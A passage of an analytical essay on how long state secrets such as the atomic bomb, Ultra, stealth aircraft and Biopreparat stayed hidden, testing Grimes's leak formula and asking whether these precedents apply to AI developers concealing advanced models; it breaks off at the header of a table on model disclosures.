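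Stimson worried that the Smyth Report would help the Soviet Union. The Americans also needed Britain's consent under the Quebec Agreement. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was surprised that the Americans wanted to publish so much, but he did not block it. Truman decided to publish after the second bomb had fallen, and newspapers carried the story on 12 August. The Army's edition of about 1,000 copies lacked its intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, because those words had been too secret to print and nobody added them later with a rubber stamp as planned.

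Some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor's chain reaction, an effect engineers call poisoning. In the August edition, Smyth mentioned that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles", as the reactors were then called. Someone removed the sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they included the deleted sentence.

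Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had read the report in great detail. The deletion may have drawn attention to the problem, although Kramish could show only that the translators had used both editions. The deletion was futile in any case, because the British edition of 1945 and a US government reprint of 1947 both kept the sentence. Smyth later listed the poisoning among the secrets he had not disclosed, but the report had disclosed the problem without naming its cause, a form of xenon.

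In 1962, Smyth still thought publishing the report had been right. He argued that once everyone knew a bomb was possible, any large industrial country could eventually build one. He said that learning about the Soviet spies had removed his last doubts, because the Soviets had already known so much. This second argument relies on hindsight, since nobody who approved the report knew about the spies, and it does not apply to countries that had no spies. Von Hippel has a more moderate view, that other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

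Smyth also doubted that Congress could have seriously debated the McMahon Act without the report. He was probably right about the technical side. Senators could read about reactors and isotope separation, but they still did not know that Roosevelt had promised to share the results with Britain. The men who wrote the rules had asked what would help a foreign bomb program, and that question did not help them identify what legislators needed to know to write a law.

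### Stealth in an election year

On 20 August 1980 William Perry, the under secretary of defense in charge of research, briefed the House Armed Services Committee on stealth and reminded members that absolute secrecy was essential. That evening ABC News broadcast a report on the program, with drawings. Two days later Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the program's existence at a press conference. In his *Statement on Stealth Technology* (1980), Brown announced aircraft that "cannot be successfully intercepted with existing air defense systems" and said the technology "alters the military balance significantly."

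President Carter was running for re-election, and Republicans were attacking him for canceling the B-1 bomber in 1977. A House subcommittee opened hearings within days.

*Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), a House Armed Services Committee report, records Defense Secretary Harold Brown's reasons for confirming the stealth program in August 1980. *Aviation Week*, the *Washington Post* and ABC had all run stories on stealth that month. Brown told a subcommittee that saying nothing would have amounted to confirmation and encouraged reporters to dig for more. Discrediting the stories would have meant deceiving the public, which he considered both wrong and unworkable. He chose instead to admit that the program existed and keep its technical details secret, creating what he called a "firebreak."

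General Richard Ellis, whose Strategic Air Command would have flown a stealth bomber, had urged the second option. He cabled the Air Force's chief of staff that the *Post* story "brought the hair up on the back of my neck" and asked him to have it discredited. Samuel Stratton, the subcommittee's chairman, was also unconvinced by Brown's approach of giving out a little information to protect the rest, which he called "a strange strategy" (Burt, 1980, *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details*).

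The most damaging evidence against Brown came from Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*. In 1978 Schemmer wrote a fairly detailed article on stealth from unclassified sources, but held it back at the Pentagon's request. On 18 August 1980 Perry offered him new information to publish and seemed anxious for it to appear by the 21st. Schemmer told him that releasing it was irresponsible. In *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* (1980), Schemmer describes the episode as "a directed leak". Two days after giving him the material, Perry told members of Congress to keep the program absolutely secret.

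Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, testified that unnamed officials had told him Carter had also approved the earlier leaks, to create an excuse for the announcement. Zumwalt named David Aaron, a White House aide, as the source of the *Post* story. Aaron denied it in writing but did not appear before the subcommittee. *White House Aide Declines to Testify on Stealth Leaks* reports that the president's lawyer raised executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep his staff's advice confidential. Carter denied any part in the leaks, though he had approved Brown's press conference. NZPA's *F.B.I. probe of leak* reports that he ordered an FBI inquiry.

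In February 1981, after Carter had lost, the subcommittee concluded that Brown's announcement was meant to make the administration "look good in an election year". It could not determine whether officials had arranged the first leaks. Stratton was a Democrat, like Carter, so the criticism was more than a partisan attack.

But Perry's testimony makes the verdict look a little too simple. He said that after an earlier *Post* story, on 28 June, he had warned Brown that too many people knew about stealth for its existence to stay secret much longer. Brown had told him to prepare new security rules in case they needed them. If that is accurate, the Pentagon expected to reveal the program soon regardless of the election. The election better explains the announcement's triumphant tone, and Perry's hurry with Schemmer, than it explains the decision to stop denying that stealth existed.

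The subcommittee also concluded that Brown had done serious damage by confirming stealth a decade before a bomber would be ready, but later evidence does not support this. Mahnken quotes a 1985 American intelligence estimate that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years. The Soviets also had plenty of earlier hints. *Aviation Week* had reported the first design studies in 1975, and Burt notes that *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*, a standard reference book, had described the Lockheed aircraft in 1979.

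Stealth fits Green and Long's second condition well. The Soviet Union had spent enormous sums on radar and could not replace it quickly, so its leaders could know about stealth for years and still be unable to do much about it. Some American strategists wanted the Soviets to try to counter it, since money spent on air defense would not go to offensive weapons. Mahnken reports that the Soviet air defense budget grew by 8 percent a year after the F-117 entered service. The Soviets had other reasons to spend on air defense, so it is hard to say how much of this growth was due to stealth.

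### Unveiling the F-117

Brown had acknowledged the technology but not any particular aircraft. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on 10 November 1988, two days after the presidential election. According to Mahnken, the Reagan administration chose that date because it did not want to be accused of playing politics with stealth, as Reagan's camp had accused Carter of doing in 1980.

The reason for revealing the jet at all was practical. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It’s Been Flying 5 Years* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that the squadron had to fly in daylight to train with other units. Holmes describes the same problem of a weapon too secret to practice with properly. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Air Force had started daytime flights by mid-December.

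Officials acknowledged 52 aircraft and three crashes but refused to discuss cost, size, speed or materials. They released a single murky photograph, taken from an angle that did not fully show the sweep of the wings or their W-shaped rear edge. Aviation Week published a grainy picture of the full outline five months later, according to its *From The Archives*. The Air Force did not show the aircraft to the public until the spring of 1990.

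### Britain's silence about Ultra

In the summer of 1945 British intelligence officials decided that even the government's own war historians must not mention Ultra. They mainly feared that other countries would choose better ciphers if they learned how many Britain had broken, and that Germans might claim they had lost the war only through trickery, as German nationalists had blamed traitors for the defeat of 1918.

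The first reason was strong while other governments still used similar machines. Some used Enigma after 1945, and according to a popular story, Britain gave captured machines to friendly countries so that it could read their messages, though there is little evidence of a deliberate scheme. By the late 1960s Enigma was obsolete, and the fear of a German legend had faded too. Much of the last decade of silence was probably due to habit and to a reluctance to release thousands of people from their promise of secrecy, because they might then think they were free to discuss later work as well.

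Former insiders eventually forced disclosure. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with the Poles, published a book on Enigma in 1973. It attracted little attention, according to Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*. Frederick Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, published in English the next year, was a sensation. He disclosed that Britain had read Enigma messages on a large scale and described how the liaison units he had organized took the results to commanders.

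Campbell points out that Winterbotham broke an oath of lifelong secrecy that he himself had administered to recruits. But the government knew about the book and let it appear. It stopped short of giving permission, since officials did not give him access to the records. He wrote largely from memory and made many mistakes, including the claim about Coventry. Louis Tordella of the NSA complained in a once-secret review, *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, that Winterbotham "knew absolutely nothing of any technical aspects of the subject". The government had chosen to let an unreliable witness speak first, but the same year it decided to release the decrypts, which allowed historians to correct him.

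In *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, Deutsch calls the book the most sweeping sensation any historical revelation had yet produced. It seemed to force historians to revise almost everything they had assumed about the war against Germany. For three decades they had attributed generals' successes to intuition or luck, when some of those generals had been reading the enemy's orders. Churchill had left Ultra out of his six-volume history of the war. Deutsch is also struck by how few historians had suspected anything.

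The delay was hard on the people who had done the work. Alan Turing died in 1954 and Alastair Denniston in 1961, and obituary writers could not explain what either man had achieved. John Ferris, the authorized historian of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, told the Jersey Evening Post about an employee who learned from an intercepted message in 1945 that his son had been killed, and was not allowed to discuss the death with his wife.

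### Colossus and the history of computing

Winterbotham knew little about machines, and Colossus stayed secret slightly longer. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, had already tried to persuade the government to declassify it. In *Ultra revelations* (2017), he says the books about Ultra gave him an excuse to ask again. The government released some information, and in July 1975 it allowed him to investigate the project and publish what he found. He presented the results in 1976 at a Los Alamos conference on the history of computing.

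Randell could describe the machine and the engineers who built it, but not exactly how Bletchley had used it to attack the Lorenz cipher. American archives released some of those details in the 1990s. Bletchley staff wrote the fullest account, a technical report of about 500 pages, in 1945, but it became public only in 2000.

By then a different history of the computer was well established. In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a huge electronic calculator at the University of Pennsylvania, and for thirty years textbooks called it the first electronic computer, although Colossus was running two years earlier. ENIAC still has a good claim to be the first general-purpose machine, because Colossus was built for one kind of codebreaking, but nobody could compare the two while only ENIAC was known.

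The secrecy also hurt Tommy Flowers, who designed Colossus. By his own account, he asked for a bank loan after the war to build a similar machine, and the bank turned him down because it did not believe it would work. He could not tell the bank that he had already built several. He also burned his drawings on official orders.

It is harder to say whether keeping Colossus secret held back computing. Turing and the mathematician Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, left Bletchley knowing that large electronic machines were reliable. Newman set up a laboratory at Manchester University, where in 1948 engineers ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory. People who had worked at Bletchley thus took some of the knowledge to their later jobs, but firms and universities that hired none of them could not learn from Colossus.

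### Who had a say

Legislators did not make any of these decisions to disclose. Truman approved the Smyth Report on the advice of the men who had run the project, and Congress saw it at the same time as the public. British ministers allowed *The Ultra Secret* to be published without asking Parliament. Brown told the House subcommittee that because he had classified stealth himself, he alone could declassify it whenever he chose.

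Members of Congress had some influence on stealth after the announcement. Several senators suspected that the administration was using stealth to avoid building a conventional bomber that Congress had demanded by 1987. One, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, accused Brown of "thwarting the will of the Congress." In June 1986, after members complained that the Pentagon was hiding the B-2 from scrutiny, the Air Force published a fact sheet that gave the program's total cost.

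The people who chose when to reveal a program usually had something to gain from the timing. Groves got a secrecy rule he could enforce, Carter's officials could answer their critics, and the Air Force could train in daylight. GCHQ benefited from staying silent, but its silence hurt historians, engineers and veterans who had no part in the decision.

The House subcommittee objected to leaving such a choice to one official with an interest in the result. It proposed that a panel review any decision to declassify the most important military secrets. The panel would consist of senior intelligence officials, the Pentagon's chief security officer and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with no members from Congress. The subcommittee also proposed that Congress consider penalties for publishing such secrets, modeled on Britain's Official Secrets Act.

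## Measuring how long secrecy held

Ultra stayed secret for 19 months, 29 years or 35 years, depending on whom it was kept from and when the count begins. The British showed American visitors their work on Enigma 19 months after learning from the Poles how to break it. They let the public read about it 29 years after Germany surrendered and 35 years after the Poles taught Britain to break Enigma.

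### Years until each audience knew

For the bomb, the table below measures secrecy from October 1939, when Roosevelt set up the uranium committee. For Ultra, it starts in July 1939, when the Poles shared their methods, and for stealth in 1974, when DARPA and the Air Force began their program.

An audience counts as knowing about a capability once at least one member has true, specific information about it, for example from a stolen report or a briefing. Rumors about a guarded fence do not count. "Legislators" means members of the legislature who held no government post and learned of the capability from officials. The press column gives the first accurate account in print, and the public column the first official acknowledgment.

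| Program | Foreign rival | Ally | Some legislators | Press | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 2 years (Soviet Union) | 2 years at most (Britain) | 4 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Ultra | 3 years (Soviet Union); Germany only after its defeat | 1½ years (United States) | 35 years | 34 years at most | 35 years |
| Stealth | 1 to 6 years (Soviet Union) | 6 years at most | 6 years at most | 1 year | 6 years for the technology, 14 for the F-117 |

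Brown's public announcement in August 1980 sets the upper limits for stealth. The Soviet figure could be as low as one year because *Aviation Week* reported the first design studies in 1975, and Soviet intelligence could have read it.

The Soviet Union learned of both wartime programs before legislators in the countries running them did, by more than two years for the bomb and about three decades for Ultra. Stealth was different because the trade press reported it first.

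These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from September 1942, when Groves took over, legislators learned of the bomb after a year and a half instead of four years, and the public after three years instead of six. The Soviet figure becomes negative, because Moscow had the British findings about a year before Groves's appointment. A writer can therefore make the project look well hidden from Congress by counting from 1939, or poorly hidden by counting from 1942, without getting a fact wrong.

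The figures depend just as much on the standard of evidence. If Marshall's letters to Dewey, which a congressional committee published in December 1945, count as news of Ultra, the press figure falls from 34 years to six. The figure for legislators also depends on who is counted. Roy Jenkins, who had worked on German messages at Bletchley, entered the House of Commons in 1948, 26 years before the other members learned the secret. The table leaves him out because he learned it before he was elected and told nobody.

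### A formula for exposure

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. He was a physicist who wanted to show that supposed hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. He assumed that a leak from any one member, deliberate or accidental, would expose the secret, and that leaks happen independently of one another. His formula, published in the journal *PLOS ONE*, is:

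*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here *L* is the chance that the secret comes out within *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know it, and *p* is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that nobody exposes it in a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so *φ* is the chance that somebody does. Grimes uses *φ* as the average number of exposures per year.

The difficult part is finding *p*. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that did come out:

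- **PRISM**, a program in which the NSA collected internet users' data. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013. With 30,000 people and six years, *p* is 4.09 in a million.
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. With 6,700 people and 25 years, *p* is 4.20 in a million.
- **The FBI forensics scandal**, in which the bureau's laboratory produced unsound evidence for criminal trials. With 500 people and six years, *p* is 245 in a million.

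To get these values, he assumed that each secret had reached a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. He then used the lowest value, about four in a million, because it was the most favorable to secrecy. Even so, he found that at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent risk of exposure.

The published formula worked only for groups of constant size. Three days after the article appeared, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that some of the article's curves were impossible. One showed the risk of exposure for 5,000 aging conspirators reaching 38 percent after 29 years and then falling, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

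Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted the point that March. When the number of people changes, *φ* changes too, and the formula has to add up its value over the whole period:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*A*), where *A* = ∫₀ᵗ *φ*(*s*) d*s*

His main results assumed groups of constant size, so they did not change.

### What it predicts for the bomb and Ultra

With *p* at 4.09 in a million, the formula gives:

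- **125,000 people for 3 years**, roughly the Manhattan Project at its peak: *φ* = 0.400, so *L* = 1 − e^(−1.20) = 70 percent.
- **10,000 people for 29 years**, roughly Bletchley's staff from the German surrender to 1974: *φ* = 0.0401, so *L* = 1 − e^(−1.16) = 69 percent.
- **5,000 people for 1 year**, an invented case closer to a company hiding a fast advance: *φ* = 0.0202, so *L* = 1 − e^(−0.0202) = 2 percent.

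The formula makes the bomb and Ultra each more likely than not to come out, but no newspaper revealed the bomb before Hiroshima, and Ultra stayed secret for the full 29 years. The formula gives about a 9 percent chance that both would hold, but two cases are too few to refute it, especially since people remember these two because they held.

The 70 percent figure for the bomb is rough because the workforce was much smaller than 125,000 for most of the war. Using Ord's estimate of 220,000 person-years in the corrected formula gives at most 59 percent. But workers who had left the project could still talk, which would raise the figure.

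A larger problem is that most of these people did not know they were making a bomb. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 of them knew, the chance of exposure within three years would fall from 70 percent to about 1 percent. Compartmentalization makes *N* far smaller than the number of workers, but the formula gives no way to estimate how much smaller.

Even when people who knew something talked, they seldom exposed the project. Grimes's estimate implies about one leak serious enough to do so over 220,000 person-years. Security officers recorded more than 1,500 leak cases. If both figures are right, only about one leak in 1,700 would be that serious.

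The formula also never puts the chance of exposure in the first year above 63 percent, even if a million people know, because *φ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Treating each person's yearly risk separately would remove this ceiling and raise the figure for the bomb from 70 to 78 percent, but it would barely change the other two results.

### What the critics say

Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) argues that Grimes's formula gives no good reason to dismiss even fairly large alleged conspiracies. One of his objections is that Grimes counted everyone at the institutions involved. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff, and the 6,700 in the Tuskegee case were a modern headcount for the whole Public Health Service.

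Grimes reasoned that overcounting the people who know a secret (*N*) lowers the estimated chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year (*p*), which favors the conspirators. If only 1,000 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, *p* would be 30 times higher. His estimate is therefore cautious only if it is applied to people who know the secret. Applying it to a whole workforce, as he did with NASA's 411,000 workers, can greatly exaggerate the chance of exposure.

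What counts as exposure is also unclear. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, also disclosed parts of what the agency was doing. Their accounts received some attention but did not settle the matter, whereas Snowden had documents that proved his account. In the Tuskegee case, researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals for years, and Peter Buxtun, the official who drew attention to the study in 1972, had tried several times before. Either case would give a different value of *p* if secrecy were counted as ending at the first disclosure.

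The formula treats everyone as equally likely to talk, but Snowden could copy thousands of files and most of his colleagues could not. It also treats each person's decision as independent, even though people who work together share loyalties and fears. Once one person has spoken safely, others may follow. After Winterbotham's book appeared, many Bletchley veterans felt free to talk.

All three of Grimes's examples are scandals in which somebody inside an institution objected to what it was doing. Hagen cites another philosopher, M R. X. Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, had taken no part in the misconduct he reported at the FBI laboratory. Most of the staff at Los Alamos and Bletchley believed in their work, so even Grimes's lowest estimate may be too high for them, though it may be too low for a program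 whose staff think it is dangerous or wrong.

There are also only three cases. Another reader in the discussion that nmrqip began complained that the FBI estimate was more than 50 times the other two, so the data could not support a general value. Using the FBI estimate raises the chance that a secret kept by 5,000 people would come out within a year from 2 percent to 51 percent. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is a fair defense of publishing the article, but a range from 2 to 51 percent would not help anyone decide whether to rely on a secret being exposed.

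### The secrets nobody can count

Grimes could use only secrets that had come out. Suppose 100 secret programs begin in the same year and each has a 2 percent chance of exposure every year, so that the average secret lasts 50 years. After 30 years, about 45 will have come out, and those will have stayed secret for 14 years on average. A historian who could see only those cases would underestimate the true average by more than a factor of three.

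This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter a sample distorts the results. Grimes accepts that it may have inflated his estimate of *p*, but thinks his other cautious choices more than make up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check, because that would require a list of the secrets people are still keeping.

The bomb, Ultra and stealth are a biased sample for a different reason. Writers cite them because they worked, mattered and stayed hidden long enough to surprise people, and rarely cite a secret weapon that a newspaper revealed in its first month, or one that failed and left nothing worth revealing. This selection makes secrecy look more durable than it usually is. Leaving out programs that are still secret has the opposite effect. The two errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

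### Public-key cryptography

GCHQ kept one of its best secrets until December 1997, so any earlier list of successful secrets would have left it out. In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and supplying these keys was difficult for the armed forces. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought sharing a key was unavoidable.

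James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ that protected British communications. After reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company, he changed his mind about whether the sender of a secure message had to know a secret. The report's unnamed author had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver, who had made it, could subtract it. The caller did not need to know any secret. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether the same could be done with an ordinary coded message, and within minutes he had a proof that it was possible in theory. He wrote it up in January 1970, but he had no practical method.

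Clifford Cocks, a colleague, found one in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends the product openly. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it requires the original primes, and finding them from the product is extremely hard if the primes are large enough. A couple of months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, produced a different scheme, and then a simple way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

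Researchers outside government soon made the same discoveries without any leak. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and that November they published a method of agreeing on keys almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ's lead lasted about six and a half years for the idea and less than three and a half for the first practical system.

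The secret outlasted the lead by more than 20 years. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that GCHQ released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after he died. That was almost 28 years after his first paper. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel.

For those 20 years, anyone could read about the method in a journal, so GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had been first. Ellis also admits that his colleagues had not anticipated another early scheme published by outsiders, Ralph Merkle and Hellman, although it proved weak. GCHQ's lead lasted less than a quarter of the 28 years it kept the discovery secret, so someone who learned of the discovery in 1997 might have overestimated how far ahead the agency had been.

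The long silence also made it harder to credit the right person. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a page honoring the three men, credits Ellis with the 1973 system based on prime numbers. Ellis credits Cocks and says his own number theory was too weak for the job.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid an industry in peacetime, a larger secret than GCHQ's few papers. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that would use genetic engineering to develop germ weapons. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The program had a higher classification than Soviet nuclear weapons.

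Up to 65,000 people worked on Soviet germ weapons, by some estimates. Most of them did not know what the work was for, according to Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. Officials told outsiders that the institutes did civilian research, and told anyone who learned of the secret work that it was defensive. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, only about 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know about the offensive program. Some of the others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, said that only a child could have failed to understand its purpose.

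The result of Grimes's formula depends heavily on who counts as knowing. If 65,000 people knew, the formula gives a more than 98 percent chance of exposure within 18 years. If the proportion at Vector was typical, about 460 people knew officially, and the chance falls to about 3 percent.

Western governments had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The United States protested repeatedly, and Soviet officials denied everything. The full scale of the program became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, sought asylum at the British embassy in Paris. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a program ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. The secret therefore lasted eight years if it ended when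 the Soviet Union's main rivals had good reason to suspect the program, or 18 years if it ended when they learned its size.

Being a police state helped the Soviet Union keep the program secret. KGB officers in each institute controlled its documents and communications, employees could not freely travel abroad, and no independent newspaper or legislature could investigate. An open society could not easily copy these conditions. But the program was also harder to hide than most, since two of the world's best-funded intelligence services had good reason to look for it, and they still missed most of it.

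Soviet officials decided to continue the cover-up after Pasechnik defected, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in May 1990 because they wanted to settle the matter without a public quarrel. By the time President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, the two governments had helped to keep it secret from their own citizens for more than two years. A British newspaper named Pasechnik and told his story only in 1994, and Zilinskas says that many people outside the security services first heard of the program then.

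## Judging whether the precedents apply to AI developers

An American AI company has no KGB officers to watch its staff, as Biopreparat did, and no Office of Censorship to call newspaper editors, as Groves did. But it also does not have to build a Hanford or ask Congress for $800 million. In 2026, AI companies withheld several powerful models and took weeks or months to report some serious accidents, which gives some idea of how these differences affect secrecy in practice.

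### Nine differences

The table compares an AI developer with the three government programs. The last column gives the effect on keeping secrets from legislators and the public, unless it names another audience.

| Feature | Bomb, Ultra and stealth | An AI developer | Secrecy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who must know | A small share of the workforce | Most researchers who use the model | Harder |
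| Physical footprint | New plants, bases and test sites | Data centers that already serve customers | Easier |
| Source of money | Legislatures | Customers and investors | Easier from legislators, harder from investors |
| Staff mobility | War, clearances and remote sites kept people in place | People move between rivals and nonprofits | Harder |
| Press freedom | Wartime censorship; a free press for stealth | A free press with specialist reporters | Harder than in wartime |
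| Closeness of rivals | Years behind on the bomb and stealth | Perhaps months behind | Harder to make last |
| Ease of copying | Rivals needed factories or manufacturing skill | A thief needs files and chips | Harder from foreign states |
| Use without exposure | Possible for Ultra, impossible for the bomb | Possible for research, risky for cyberattacks | Easier for research |
| Who can stop the work | Presidents and ministers, and Congress through money | Mostly the company's own leaders | Easier |

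A pipefitter at Oak Ridge could do his job without knowing what the plant made, but a researcher who works with an AI model all day soon finds out what it can do. A company therefore cannot use a model to speed up its research without revealing the advance to its researchers, though it can still hide how the model works. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, "employee-like access" to its systems, except for model architectures (the internal designs).

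A satellite photograph can show a data center, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a secret model. Outsiders may still notice when a developer moves chips from one use to the other. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo to expect a "very strong model", code-named Spud, within weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* adds that OpenAI planned to close its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other work. Sora's users would have noticed the closure even if the memo had not reached the press.

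AI differs most from the bomb in how easily a thief could copy it. By Ord's figures, separating uranium isotopes took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and a spy could not steal a separation plant. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are computer files that can be copied. Companies guard weights more closely than other files, but their general security record is not reassuring. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan 2026).

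*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. The claim comes from people who had spent a year working out how to run a national AI project. It would be hard to prove or disprove in public, but the Soviet record of espionage is a reason to take it seriously.

The lead over rivals also looks much shorter than it was for the bomb. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, security flaws that nobody has yet reported, in major operating systems and browsers. Four months later OpenAI said it could not rule out a comparable ability in its own model, Astra. The companies used different tests and chose when to announce their results, so four months is only a rough estimate of the lead. But a company with rivals this close risks keeping a secret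 that others have already published, as GCHQ's cryptographers did.

An AI company would find it easier to avoid Congress than Groves did, because hardly anyone outside the company can stop its research. But it would have much more trouble than he did keeping the work secret from its staff, the press and its rivals. It would probably fail to keep a major advance secret for six years, though a fast jump might take far less time.

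### A state project or a private industry

All this assumes that companies stay in charge, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to take over. In "The Project", part IV of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that between late 2026 and 2028 a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location to work on what would in effect be a national defense project. The government would not have to own the companies and might instead hire them as it hires Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

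His main reasons are that no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its models, that a chief executive should not command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that companies racing one another would rush past safety problems. He presents the project as something he predicts rather than recommends, although he also calls it the only sane option.

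If he is right, several rows of the table would change. He expects the researchers to undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and to have less freedom to leave, much as at Los Alamos. That would make it easier to hide the work from the public. But he also expects Congress to vote trillions of dollars for it, so at least some legislators would have to know.

Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, we should have expected a Manhattan Project for electricity, because every arms factory depends on electric power. Yet the American government never confined the country's electrical engineers to secret work. It buys steel, engines and computers from an open industry and keeps only the last steps of making a weapon secret. These critics expect AI to be used in thousands of products, with the government as one customer among many.

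The disagreement is about how much work it takes to turn a general-purpose model into a weapon. If it takes a great deal, the government can guard that work without guarding the model. Mythos is evidence against the critics, because Anthropic trained it as a general assistant and found that it could break into well-defended software without a person guiding it. But the critics have been right about ownership so far. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and the government left the company privately owned.

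Some scholars doubt that the Manhattan Project is a useful comparison at all. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written in about 2019, argue that the bomb's builders had five things that AI researchers lack:

- a mature science to build on
- one clearly defined problem
- most of the world's experts in one place, working for one employer
- almost unlimited money
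- the fear of a Nazi bomb

They prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private firms built piece by piece before governments regulated it.

Events have overtaken their argument about money. Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in modern terms, and no AI project was then close to that. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's estimate that the project took 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Companies had committed roughly that much a year to a single private data-center venture, Stargate. (Ord puts the peak at a two-thousandth of GDP, which seems too low. Most of the $2 billion went out over three years, in an economy of a little over $200 billion a year, so even the average was about 0.3 percent.)

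Their point about a clearly defined problem has held up better. Everyone at Trinity could see that the bomb had worked, but AI researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence. This matters for secrecy because a company might achieve something important without being sure it had, and its staff could honestly disagree about whether there was anything to disclose. Martin and Halina accept one similarity, which is that the experts who build such a technology may have little say in how others use it.

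Ord defends the comparison but thinks readers should treat the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. He points out that the world is not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies are not weapons, and that companies may do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s. His point about weapons is weaker than it was in 2022, now that some models can attack hardened computer systems. His point about companies is the strongest reason for caution about all three precedents, because they were government programs, and governments could punish people who disclosed secrets.

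Politicians have used the analogy less carefully. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a plan to connect the Energy Department's laboratories, universities and AI companies for scientific research. Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter, quotes the order as calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump announced the mission publicly, whereas Roosevelt never announced the Manhattan Project.

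On 4 October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will coordinate federal policy and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. A month later the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Neither body runs research. By November 2026 the government was coordinating the companies rather than absorbing them, though Aschenbrenner's forecast has until 2028 to come true.

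### When outsiders learned of the models

| Model | First known internal use | First press report | Official disclosure | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
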